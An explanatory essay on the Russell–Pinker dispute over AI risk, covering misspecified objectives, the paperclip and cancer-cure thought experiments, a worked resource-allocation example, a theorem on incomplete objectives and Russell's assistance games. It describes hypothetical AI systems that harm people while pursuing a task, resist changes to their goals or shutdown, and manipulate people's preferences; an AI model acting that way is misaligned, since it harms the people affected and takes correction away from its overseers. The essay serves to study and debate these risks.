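# Wrongly stated goals instead of malice: Stuart Russell's argument about AI risk and Steven Pinker's response

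## Two accounts of how AI could be dangerous

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day do great harm to humanity rest on two different accounts of what would go wrong. In the first, a machine comes to want power, or comes to hate people, and turns on its makers. In the second, the machine has no such feelings and does very well what its makers told it to do, but they told it to do the wrong thing. Films such as *The Terminator* have made the first account famous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the second. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects both, and his dispute with Russell is about the second.

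Russell calls the danger of a wrongly stated goal the King Midas problem. Midas, a king in Greek myth, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold as well. He suffered only because the words of his wish didn't match what he wanted; no one in the story bore him ill will or cheated him. Russell compared this to AI in an interview with Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, where he imagined a robot that pursues its objective brilliantly and destroys mankind simply because the objective was wrong.

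An objective here is whatever people build or train a machine to achieve. People often write it as a number, such as the points a player wins in a game or the bottles a factory makes in a day. In optimization, the machine predicts the number that each available action would produce and chooses the action with the highest. The machine gives no weight to anything the number leaves out. Conn gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the family's cat. It does so without malice, because its objective covers protein and taste but not what a pet means to a family. An objective is misspecified when it differs in this way from what the people who set it wanted.

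Another term that comes up constantly in the debate is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives or feelings to something that may not have them, as when a driver accuses a car of refusing to start out of spite. The first account is very open to this criticism. People often abuse power over others, so it is easy to suppose that a very clever machine would too. The second account assumes no motive beyond the objective, and many of its proponents begin by rejecting the first.

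### From Wiener's warning to Hawking's remark

The second account goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief, common at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from the record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He argued that, to that extent, they had already escaped their maker's full control.

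Wiener's warning has two parts, and later retellings tend to keep only the first. If a person and a machine work together and the person has not fully conveyed the purpose of the work, the results will be disappointing. The machine may also act so fast, and so irrevocably, that nobody has the information to intervene before it finishes. Where both conditions hold, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His point about speed addresses the obvious objection that people could just switch the machine off. He thought they could, but that they might not know they should until it was too late.

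In one of Wiener's examples, a factory owner programs the plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production, leaving him with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell. In another, a government trains a learning machine on war games to automate the decision to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country does not survive. Wiener also used fables, including "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment after factory machinery kills his son.

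One of the fables, unlike the rest, is about malice. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman releases a genie who has vowed to kill him. Wiener did not keep the two accounts strictly apart. In the same article, he compared machines to slaves, argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and took seriously the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind.

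The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two accounts more clearly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defined as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He warned that anthropomorphism leads to many mistakes about such an intellect, and he described two imaginary machines to counter it. One has the overriding goal of serving humanity and no wish to rebel or free itself. The other has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resists any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom argued that both are possible because great intelligence does not bring human motives with it, whether good or bad.

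Later in the paper he used the paperclips again, this time to illustrate an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. Pinker agrees with the lesson of the first use, that intelligence and goals are separate things, but he finds it absurd that competent people might build the paperclip machine by mistake.

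The paperclip machine is an illustration, and nobody, Bostrom included, offered it as a forecast. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI risk, explains that paperclips were chosen because such a machine is very unlikely ever to exist and because paperclips stir no feelings, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war. The entry credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rather than to Bostrom. In a March 2003 mailing list post, Yudkowsky mentioned a machine making endless paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper some months later, but it is not known when he wrote it, so who had the idea first remains an open question. Yudkowsky has also said that he meant a different problem, in which people give the machine some other goal and its internal workings settle on one that looks arbitrary to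 a human observer. Careful wording of the goal would not prevent this failure of learning. Bostrom's text plainly describes a design mistake, and his version is the one that entered the public argument.

The best-known statement of the contrast came from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Readers of the discussion site Reddit began sending him questions in July 2015, and his answers came out that October. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the answers on AI with the questions that prompted them. One question came from a teacher of AI courses, who wrote about what the teacher calls "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher tells students that the media exaggerate the danger. The teacher also tells them that software has no motives or evil morality, that it ruthlessly optimizes a function people wrote, and that the real hazard is odd behavior in rare cases, as with any complicated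 code.

Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say about AI, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and if those goals did not match ours, we would be in trouble. He compared the AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who does not hate ants but will still flood an anthill in the project's area.

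The teacher and Hawking described the machine in much the same way, as software that only optimizes what people wrote. The teacher found this reassuring, while Hawking saw it as the danger. They disagreed mostly because they had machines of different capability in mind. A program that misbehaves in rare cases is a nuisance if it is weak, but it can be dangerous if it is very powerful.

The anthill analogy also fits the second account less closely than the Midas story does. It illustrates how people could be harmed by something indifferent to them, but not how a misstated goal could lead to that harm, because the ants never gave the engineer any instructions.

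### Russell and Pinker on Edge.org

Russell and Pinker had both taken part in a written discussion of AI the year before. On 14 November 2014 Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas, published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and invited replies of up to 500 words. Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had recently warned publicly about AI, and Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject. Lanier thought the alarm was misplaced. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that talk of computers taking over imposes a religious story on an ordinary technical field, and that if cheap killer drones ever spread, the problem would be the drones themselves, whatever was steering them.

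Pinker agreed that the fears were overblown, but for different reasons. AI dystopias, he wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributed history's despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate, not to their intelligence, and saw no reason why intelligence should make a machine behave like them.

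The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to several of the contributors in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. It welcomed Pinker's premise and noted that Bostrom holds the same view under the name of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's capability and its goals can vary independently. MIRI also agreed with Pinker that picturing a superhuman AI as a megalomaniac despot is anthropomorphism. Its worry was that control of resources helps with almost any goal, so a machine could take them from people without any desire to dominate.

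Russell's comment, posted after most of the others, was titled "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell did not claim that this proves anything about AI. He complained that many contributors were answering weak arguments, such as the one in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious and evil, and ignoring the stronger ones. The main concern, he wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions." People set the standard for what counts as high quality, and if that standard omits something they care about, a powerful optimizer may push it to an extreme. Russell likened this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly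 what you ask for, not what you want."

In these comments, Pinker was attacking the first account, and Russell, who did not mention him, was defending the second. Everything Pinker wrote there about despots and primates could be true without making Russell's machine any safer, because that machine has no lust for power.

### What Pinker already knew by 2020

Pinker had heard the other version. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) repeated the alpha-male charge, but he also considered the worry that a machine might be so clever at one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would run over the others, such as human safety. He dismissed this worry, arguing that AI progresses slowly and that engineers will build in safeguards as they go. Russell also wrote an essay for Edge that year, in which he put his point more compactly than before: "being better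 at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions."

By 2018 Pinker was using Russell's own image to discuss the argument. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he went through the examples of Midas, the genie and the paperclips, and used the researchers' term "value alignment problem" for the difficulty of making a machine's aims match what people want. He called the scenarios self-refuting and quoted Russell in support of the view that making AI safe is just part of making AI. He returned to the subject through a discussion of Wiener in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Russell discussed his response to Pinker's arguments with Michael Shermer on Skeptic magazine's podcast.

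Pinker and Russell finally debated the question in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, a podcast episode hosted by Lucas Perry that the Future of Life Institute released on 15 June 2020. Pinker, a professor of psychology at Harvard, studies vision, language and social relations and had written ten books, several of them for a wide public. Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, and had recently set out his worries at length in *Human Compatible*. The institute was not a neutral venue, since it campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and Hawking had sat on its scientific advisory board. The conversation covered the intellectual history of AI, how machine intelligence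 compares with the human mind, and then AI's benefits and risks. The longest part, a little over forty minutes, was about whether superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

Pinker therefore already knew Russell's argument when the two spoke on the podcast, and had published his reasons for rejecting it. He opened by conceding, as he had in 2014, that what an agent wants and how it gets it are logically separate questions.

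## Russell's case: a capable machine with the wrong objective

Russell's argument starts from the separation that Pinker conceded. If skill at reaching goals is one thing and the choice of goals is another, then a more skillful machine is only as good as its goals, and those come from the people who build it. Russell has put the argument in slightly different words since 2014. Written out in full, it has four premises:

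1. People build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and leaving it to find the best way of achieving it.
2. People cannot state everything they care about completely and correctly, so the objective of any machine that acts in the wider world will omit or misstate something.
3. A machine that optimizes its objective will give up whatever the objective omits, wherever doing so raises the score at all.
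4. A more capable machine can find and carry out more of these trades, including some that nobody foresaw and nobody can stop in time.

So as long as people build AI this way, a mistake in the objective does more damage the better the machine is at its job.

Russell (2022) wrote in *If We Succeed* that a catastrophe would require only a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly. The premises do not mention consciousness, hostility or a wish to dominate. In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he gave a practical reason for leaving consciousness out. Engineers can work on the problem of badly chosen objectives, but he wrote that they would have no way to work on preventing a spontaneously evil machine, which he also thought "vanishingly unlikely".

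Russell proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives. He thinks the fixed objective is the only part of the problem they can change, since they can't change the limits of human foresight or the way optimization works.

### The standard model

Russell calls the method of fixed objectives the standard model and traces the thinking behind it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, works out how to heal a patient and does not ask whether to. In 1662 the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty: a person should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest average. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead of money, with utility measuring how much an outcome is worth to the person concerned. In 1944 the mathematician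 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

One of these rules forbids preferences that run in a circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and will end up where they began with less money. Rules like this one don't limit what a person may want. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent already had preferences. As Russell remarked in the Future of Life Institute conversation, they never discussed how it might rationally acquire them.

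When AI began as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a definition of intelligence, and they settled on one about success: the better a machine's choices are likely to serve the objectives it has, the more intelligent it is. A route planner, for example, is given a destination and the distance or travel time for each stretch of road, and it searches for the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns the behavior with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article of October 2019, Russell noted that such algorithms accept any reward signal, so nothing in the method screens out a bad one.

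Other fields use the same approach, which Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls "a pillar of twentieth-century technology". Control engineers minimize a cost function, such as the squared distance between a vehicle's path and the desired path. Statisticians minimize a loss function, operations researchers maximize rewards, and economists maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. All of these fields study how to reach an objective but offer little guidance on how to choose it. Russell told Pinker that he himself bore some responsibility for the standard model, because the first three editions of his textbook taught AI that way.

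Russell thinks it was a mistake to take a definition of intelligence that suits people and apply it to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but a machine is not, and its objective is only somebody's attempt to write down what people want.

People can sometimes state an objective completely. Russell gives the example of backgammon, where the whole objective is a reward that stays at zero until the game ends and is then a number between –192 and +192, depending on who won and by how much. He contrasts this with a person enjoying a garden. Smelling a rose is worth something, but not a hundred times in a row, and pricking a finger on a thorn counts against the visit. The value of being in the garden also depends on what comes next, which might be a wedding or a long prison sentence. AI's long run of victories at board games therefore offers little reassurance on this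 point, because games are the rare case in which people can write the objective down.

How far today's chatbots and agents fit the standard model is a matter of dispute. Russell's argument in 2020 was about machines that do.

### A cure for cancer

An objective can seem good and still be wrong. Russell's example in the Future of Life Institute conversation was curing cancer, which almost anyone would call a good goal for an AI. Pinker summarized the version in Russell's book, in which the machine conscripts people as experimental subjects and gives them tumors.

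Trials of new treatments are slow, partly because researchers have to wait for people who have the right disease and agree to take part. A machine that gave tumors to millions of people could test many treatments at once. If the objective measures only how soon a cure arrives, this plan scores higher than any plan that waits for volunteers, and the subjects' suffering doesn't count against it. The machine has understood the instruction and has no grudge against the people it experiments on.

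Russell said that people are not very good at judging the consequences of goals that sound innocuous, and that examples of these goals going wrong are meant to counter the idea that there is a simple solution. Someone proposes an objective, and a critic looks for a way of achieving it that nobody would want. If the objective is to make everyone happy, the critic describes a machine that produces only pleasure, as measured in the brain's pleasure center, to show that people mean more than that by happiness. Moral philosophers argue in much the same way. Russell compared the method to G. E. Moore's objection to defining a good decision as one that maximizes pleasure, which nobody calls naive.

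A thought experiment can prove that an objective is inadequate without proving that any engineer would use it, and much of Pinker's objection is about whether an engineer would.

### Why more goals do not remove the problem

Unlike the cancer machine, which has one goal, real machines have several. Pinker pointed out that car designers do not aim only for speed, but also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. A cancer machine that also had the goals of harming nobody and respecting consent would not follow the plan above.

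Russell replied that "multiple goals are just a single goal." Researchers have studied decisions with several goals for more than fifty years, under the name of multi-attribute utility theory. As an everyday example, he mentioned the software that Uber uses to get a passenger to the airport. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and costs $20, and another takes 40 minutes and costs $14. If a minute is worth 50 cents to the passenger, the totals are $35 and $34, so the slower route is better. At 70 cents a minute, the totals are $41 and $42, so the faster route is better. Once the software has a weight for each goal, it can combine time and money into a single number for each route and rank the routes by that number.

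The same is true of any set of weighted goals, however long. Together they give the machine a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. Strict rules also create a ranking. A rule that a car must never exceed the speed limit ranks every future in which it speeds below every future in which it doesn't. If the designers list several goals without a way to weigh them, the machine has no basis for choosing when they conflict, so somebody has to set the weights or leave the outcome to chance.

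Russell therefore called the contrast between single and multiple goals a red herring. The machine's ranking needs to match the one people would give, and he thought that it inevitably would not. Having many goals even adds a way to go wrong, since a designer can list all the right goals but weight them incorrectly.

But the main problem is omission. Scholars have tried to list what people care about, and Russell mentioned the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs as an example. In his view, these lists cover things people already argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals, but leave out things like the color of the sky. Nobody is now considering whether to make the sky orange with pink stripes, so nobody thinks to write down a preference, yet a great many people would be upset if someone did it. Russell said that an objective with a thousand terms probably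 lacks another million that it should include.

This example is better than it may look, because when people list what they care about, they tend to leave out things they think no one can change, and a very capable machine can change more of those things. A list that was long enough for one machine may therefore be too short for a more capable one, even if human values have not changed.

Pinker's car is still a fair example of something that works. Russell conceded that adding terms to an objective can reduce the risk, although he called this a completely broken way to design AI. He allows that the standard model is acceptable when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. A car's scope is narrow, since it can go only where its driver steers it, and engineers have had more than a century to find out how it hurts people. The machines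 Russell worries about have a very wide scope because they can act in most of the ways a person can.

### What happens to the things left out

The argument so far does not explain why leaving something out of the objective would lead to harm. If the objective does not mention the color of the sky, the machine might simply leave the sky alone.

Russell stated the argument mathematically in "Of Myths and Moonshine", his 2014 comment for Edge. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. He told Pinker in 2020 that this happens "under fairly general algebraic conditions". Changing a variable outside the objective can raise the score if it frees money, land, time or energy for something the objective includes. The objective doesn't penalize the change,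 so the machine has no reason to stop short of the limit.

In a small example, a town has 100 units of resources to share among food, housing, medicine and clean air. The true value of any division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. The logarithm is convenient because it rises more slowly as an amount grows, so each extra unit of food is worth less than the one before. It also falls without limit as an amount approaches zero, so a total lack of anything is ruinous. The objective of the town's planning machine includes only food, housing and medicine.

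| Food, housing and medicine (each) | Clean air | Stated score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 9.66 | 12.88 |
| 30 | 10 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 33 | 1 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| 33.33 | 0.01 | 10.52 | 5.91 |

The equal split in the top row is the best one for the town. From there, every unit the machine takes from clean air raises its stated score. The gains shrink quickly, but the machine keeps going as long as there is any gain at all. The last step raises the stated score by 0.03 and lowers the true value by 4.58. If the machine could keep cutting clean air toward zero, the stated score would never exceed 10.52, while the true value would fall without limit.

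The table also shows why competence matters. If a clumsy planner brought clean air down only to 10, the town would lose 0.37 of true value, which people might not notice. A better planner with the same objective lowers clean air further, and nearly all of the damage occurs near the end of that decline.

A faulty objective may not do harm at first. Suppose the town starts with 10 units each of food, housing and medicine and 70 of clean air, which gives a true value of 11.16. As the machine moves resources out of clean air, the stated score and the true value both rise, until the true value peaks at 12.88 when all four amounts are 25. After that, the stated score keeps rising while the true value falls. Someone who judged the machine by its early results would conclude that its objective was good.

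Adding clean air to the objective fixes that omission but does not protect against the next one. If the townspeople care about only these four things, the stated score now equals the true value, and the machine settles on 25 units of each. But suppose they also care about a fifth thing, such as safety, which draws on the same 100 units. An equal split would give 20 units of each and a true value of 14.98. The machine, whose objective lists only four things, cuts safety to 0.01. Compared with the equal split, this raises the stated score from 11.98 to 12.88 but lowers the true value to 8.27.

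### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Both worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and they thanked him for his advice. This connection is a reason to look closely at the proof's assumptions, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

In their model, the world has a number of attributes that a person cares about, each measured so that more is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world bit by bit and, in the long run, raises the objective as high as possible. The person knows nothing else about how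 the robot will behave.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this creates to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. They remark that the result is unsurprising and that the final state need not be bad, since an attribute's minimum might be quite comfortable.

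Their main theorem identifies when optimizing an incomplete objective is bad. For any level of true value, however low, optimizing the objective is guaranteed to bring the true value down to that level or below if a single omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is true whichever attributes the person listed, provided at least one is missing, and whichever algorithm the robot uses. The guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of true value, the possible combinations of attributes that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and does not stretch off to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

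Diminishing returns usually cause this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value of a small increase in it, divided by the room that increase takes up. In the town, the sensitivity of a good is 1 divided by its quantity. At the equal split, all four goods have the same sensitivity. Once clean air is down to 1 and the others are at 33, a little more clean air is worth 33 times as much as the same amount of food, but the machine is still trading clean air away.

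The result has limits, and they show where someone who doubts Russell's conclusion could press:

- Without competition for resources, there is no harm. If clean air cost the town nothing that food, housing or medicine could use, the machine would gain nothing by cutting it. The model rules this case out by assuming that everything competes.
- A high enough floor caps the loss. If a law or a physical fact kept clean air from falling below 5 units, the machine would stop there, with a true value of 11.98 where the best possible is 12.88.
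- Interchangeable goods are safe. If the true value were just the total number of units, every division of the 100 units would be worth 100, and the machine could cut clean air to nothing without making the town any worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give their own example, in which the harm is moderate rather than catastrophic. A website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

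The theorem turns Russell's "often" into a precise condition, but it does not establish that the condition holds for everything people value. It describes where optimization ends up, without estimating how long that takes or how low the floors are in the real world. Whether the condition holds for the color of the sky depends on whether a machine could gain anything by altering it. Russell expects a very capable machine to find a use for almost any resource, but that is a separate argument with its own critics. Engineers can set floors, but only for things they have thought of, and Russell's argument about wrong objectives concerns the things they overlook.

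Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identified ways to fix the problem within their model, one of which is to have the robot leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. If the objective values the listed attributes correctly, any rise in the score is then a rise in true value. This is hard in practice because the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has named.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective regularly. This doesn't help without further assumptions, because in the worst case the robot immediately wrecks an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the safest course is never to switch it on. Revision does help if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an unlisted attribute only as much as needed to raise a listed one. The person can then list the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, let the robot work for a while, and change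 the list before the trades do more harm than good. In the town that started with 70 units of clean air, the three-item list works well while clean air is plentiful, and the person has to change it when clean air falls to 25.

This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does nothing to stop them from changing its objective. The first condition is Wiener's point about speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but they add that each is hard to put into practice even by itself.

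### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell proposes changing both a machine's objective and the information it has about that objective. He sets out three principles in *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. It ultimately learns about them from what people do, including what they choose, ask for, forbid and leave alone.

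The first principle is in a sense another fixed objective, but what it requires depends on preferences in people's heads, and the machine has only evidence about those. Russell regards the standard model as the special case in which people have stated their preferences completely and correctly, so the machine has nothing left to learn about them.

He and his colleagues formalized the idea as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot begins with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. Russell illustrates this with a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. It should conclude that the owner wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. Passive watching is a slow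 way to learn, so it is better for the owner to explain where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. Both have a reason to do so, since both gain when the robot understands more.

Uncertainty about what people want changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can reduce it. Suppose a machine is considering a change to the world and judges that there is a 90 percent chance that people would value the change at +10 and a 10 percent chance that they would value it at –50. The average is +4. If the machine can learn nothing more, it should go ahead, just as a machine with a fixed objective equal to that average would. If it can ask first, it goes ahead only when the answer is favorable, which raises its expected result to +9. It should therefore ask unless the burden of asking outweighs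 this gain of 5. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason to consult anyone about its goal, because no answer could alter that goal.

Russell lists several results from this framework. Under certain assumptions, a robot that solves an assistance game never leaves people worse off on average than they would be without it. It has a reason to let them switch it off, which matters to the separate question of whether machines would resist being switched off. It also tends to avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value it does not know, a precaution the town's planning machine did not take with clean air.

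That guarantee rests on assumptions about the robot's initial probabilities. A robot that starts by giving zero probability to the idea that people care about the color of the sky will never learn that they do, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Designers no longer have to list everything people want, but they still have to avoid ruling any of it out, which is much easier, though not trivial.

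Learning from behavior brings other difficulties. People make mistakes, so their behavior is an unreliable guide to what they want. Russell points out that if a machine assumed that people always act rationally, it might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the player preferred to lose. People also differ in what they want, and some want to do harm.

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell himself raised the difficulty that people's preferences change and that a machine can help to change them. A machine whose objective is to satisfy preferences can succeed by giving people what they want or by leading them to want what is easy to give. Russell argues that the programs that select content on social media already do something similar, because users whose clicks are predictable are easier to satisfy than users with varied tastes. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote,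 so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

In his earlier essay, Russell proposed that the machine satisfy the preferences a person had originally, so that it would gain nothing by giving that person new ones. This does block the manipulation, but people form and revise their preferences through education, friendship and experience. A machine bound to the original preferences would have to disregard every change of mind, including those that people were glad to have made. By 2022 Russell was treating the matter as open, and asked whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035 or some average over time.

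Russell told Pinker that anything the machine does will have some effect on what people want. Requiring it to leave their preferences unchanged is therefore too strict, but it shouldn't be free to change them however it likes. The machine would need to tell reasonable changes from unreasonable ones, and Russell said that nobody knows how it could do that.

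## Pinker's case: intelligence is not ambition, and the Midas stories refute themselves

Russell's proposal is worthwhile only if engineers would otherwise build and release machines like the ones he describes, and Pinker thinks they wouldn't. He gave his reasons in his 2015 Edge essay, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in a 2019 essay for *Possible Minds*, a collection about AI based on one of Norbert Wiener's books. He reused some passages almost word for word, but his main reason for confidence changed. In 2015 he relied mostly on the slow pace of AI research, in 2018 on what it means to be intelligent, and in 2019 on the institutions that make technology safe.

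### Why people want power and a machine might not

Pinker began by reconstructing the reasoning behind the fear that a machine will take over. People are more intelligent than animals and have used that advantage to domesticate some species and exterminate others. Technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones. By this reasoning, an AI more intelligent than people would do the same to us. In Popular Science, he wrote that this fear makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

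Pinker thinks that intelligence doesn't require ambition. The two occur together in humans because our reasoning evolved through natural selection, which is a competition and so also gave us goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. The strength of these goals varies from person to person, and the ability to solve problems doesn't depend on them. Engineers building an intelligent machine have no reason to copy them, just as engineers who wanted flight had no reason to copy an eagle's appetite for prey.

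A machine's designers don't have to reproduce the bundle. Pinker's example of a different bundle is the shmoo, a creature from Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. He wrote that a designed system could just as easily think like a shmoo as like a conqueror. In the 2015 essay, he also found it telling that people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

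This is a good argument against inferring ambition from intelligence. That inference is based on a single highly intelligent species, and Pinker explains why that species is a poor guide to machines. He has not shown that a designed machine would be harmless, since the shmoo is only one possible design.

Most of Pinker's critics accepted his argument but called it beside the point. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that no serious AI expert worries about an "evil" superintelligence or an alpha-male one. Haggstrom (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, was harsher. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sat on a panel with Pinker in Brussels in October 2017, where he explained how a machine might adopt goals such as acquiring resources because they help with some other goal. By his own, hostile account, Pinker then made an argument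 that this explanation had already answered. But the idea of malicious AI that Pinker attacked was in circulation. Journalists did illustrate articles about AI with stills from *The Terminator*, and the teacher who wrote to Hawking had to keep talking students out of the same idea.

### How much a very intelligent machine could do

Pinker's other objections to the takeover story concern power. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep gaining until it could solve any problem. He describes it as a collection of gadgets, each containing knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children, while computers have them for simulating the climate or sorting millions of accounting records. If he is right, there is no single human level for a machine to exceed.

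Knowledge also takes time to acquire. Pinker contrasts real machines with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future from them. A real machine has to form explanations and test them against the world, one domain at a time, and faster chips don't speed up those tests. Pinker also borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined an AI that designs a better processor for itself. Somebody still has to manufacture the processor, in a factory that needs a great deal of energy, imported materials and specialized equipment. Pinker concludes that the AI would be a brain in a vat without people's cooperation.

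Pinker aimed these points at the takeover story, but they bear on Russell's argument too. That argument depends on a machine capable enough to make harmful tradeoffs that nobody can stop in time. If the machine gains knowledge and equipment slowly, people have longer to notice that something is wrong.

Pinker's doubts about human-level AI have aged worse than the rest of his case. In 2015 he wrote that it was still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, and that nobody would have enough economic motive to build a machine that matched the whole human mind. In 2018 he said he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, and called the concept barely coherent. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, replied that there were at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard. The reply appeared in *Steven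 Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019), a long attack on Pinker's scholarship.

In *Enlightenment Wars*, his 2019 retrospective on his book, Pinker added that the neural networks behind recent successes had an understanding "onion-skin thin". He pointed out that a translation network couldn't paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it. Language models, which are also neural networks, now do both routinely. This doesn't undermine his point about motives, which does not depend on how capable machines become.

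### The newer fear

Pinker treated the King Midas problem as a separate and later story than the one about evil robots. He wrote in 2018 that once evil robots "started to seem too kitschy to take seriously", the guardians against existential threats spotted a new apocalypse. He implied that people who needed something to dread had replaced a fear that was becoming embarrassing.

Pinker called the worry about wrongly stated goals the newer threat, which is wrong as a history of the idea. Wiener published his warning in 1960, and Pinker himself, in the 2019 essay, traced the worry to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, where Wiener compared a learning machine to a genie that is under no obligation to decide as people would. Pinker has a better case if he meant the order in which the two fears reached the public. The argument's age has no bearing on whether it is sound,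 and Pinker went on to answer it.

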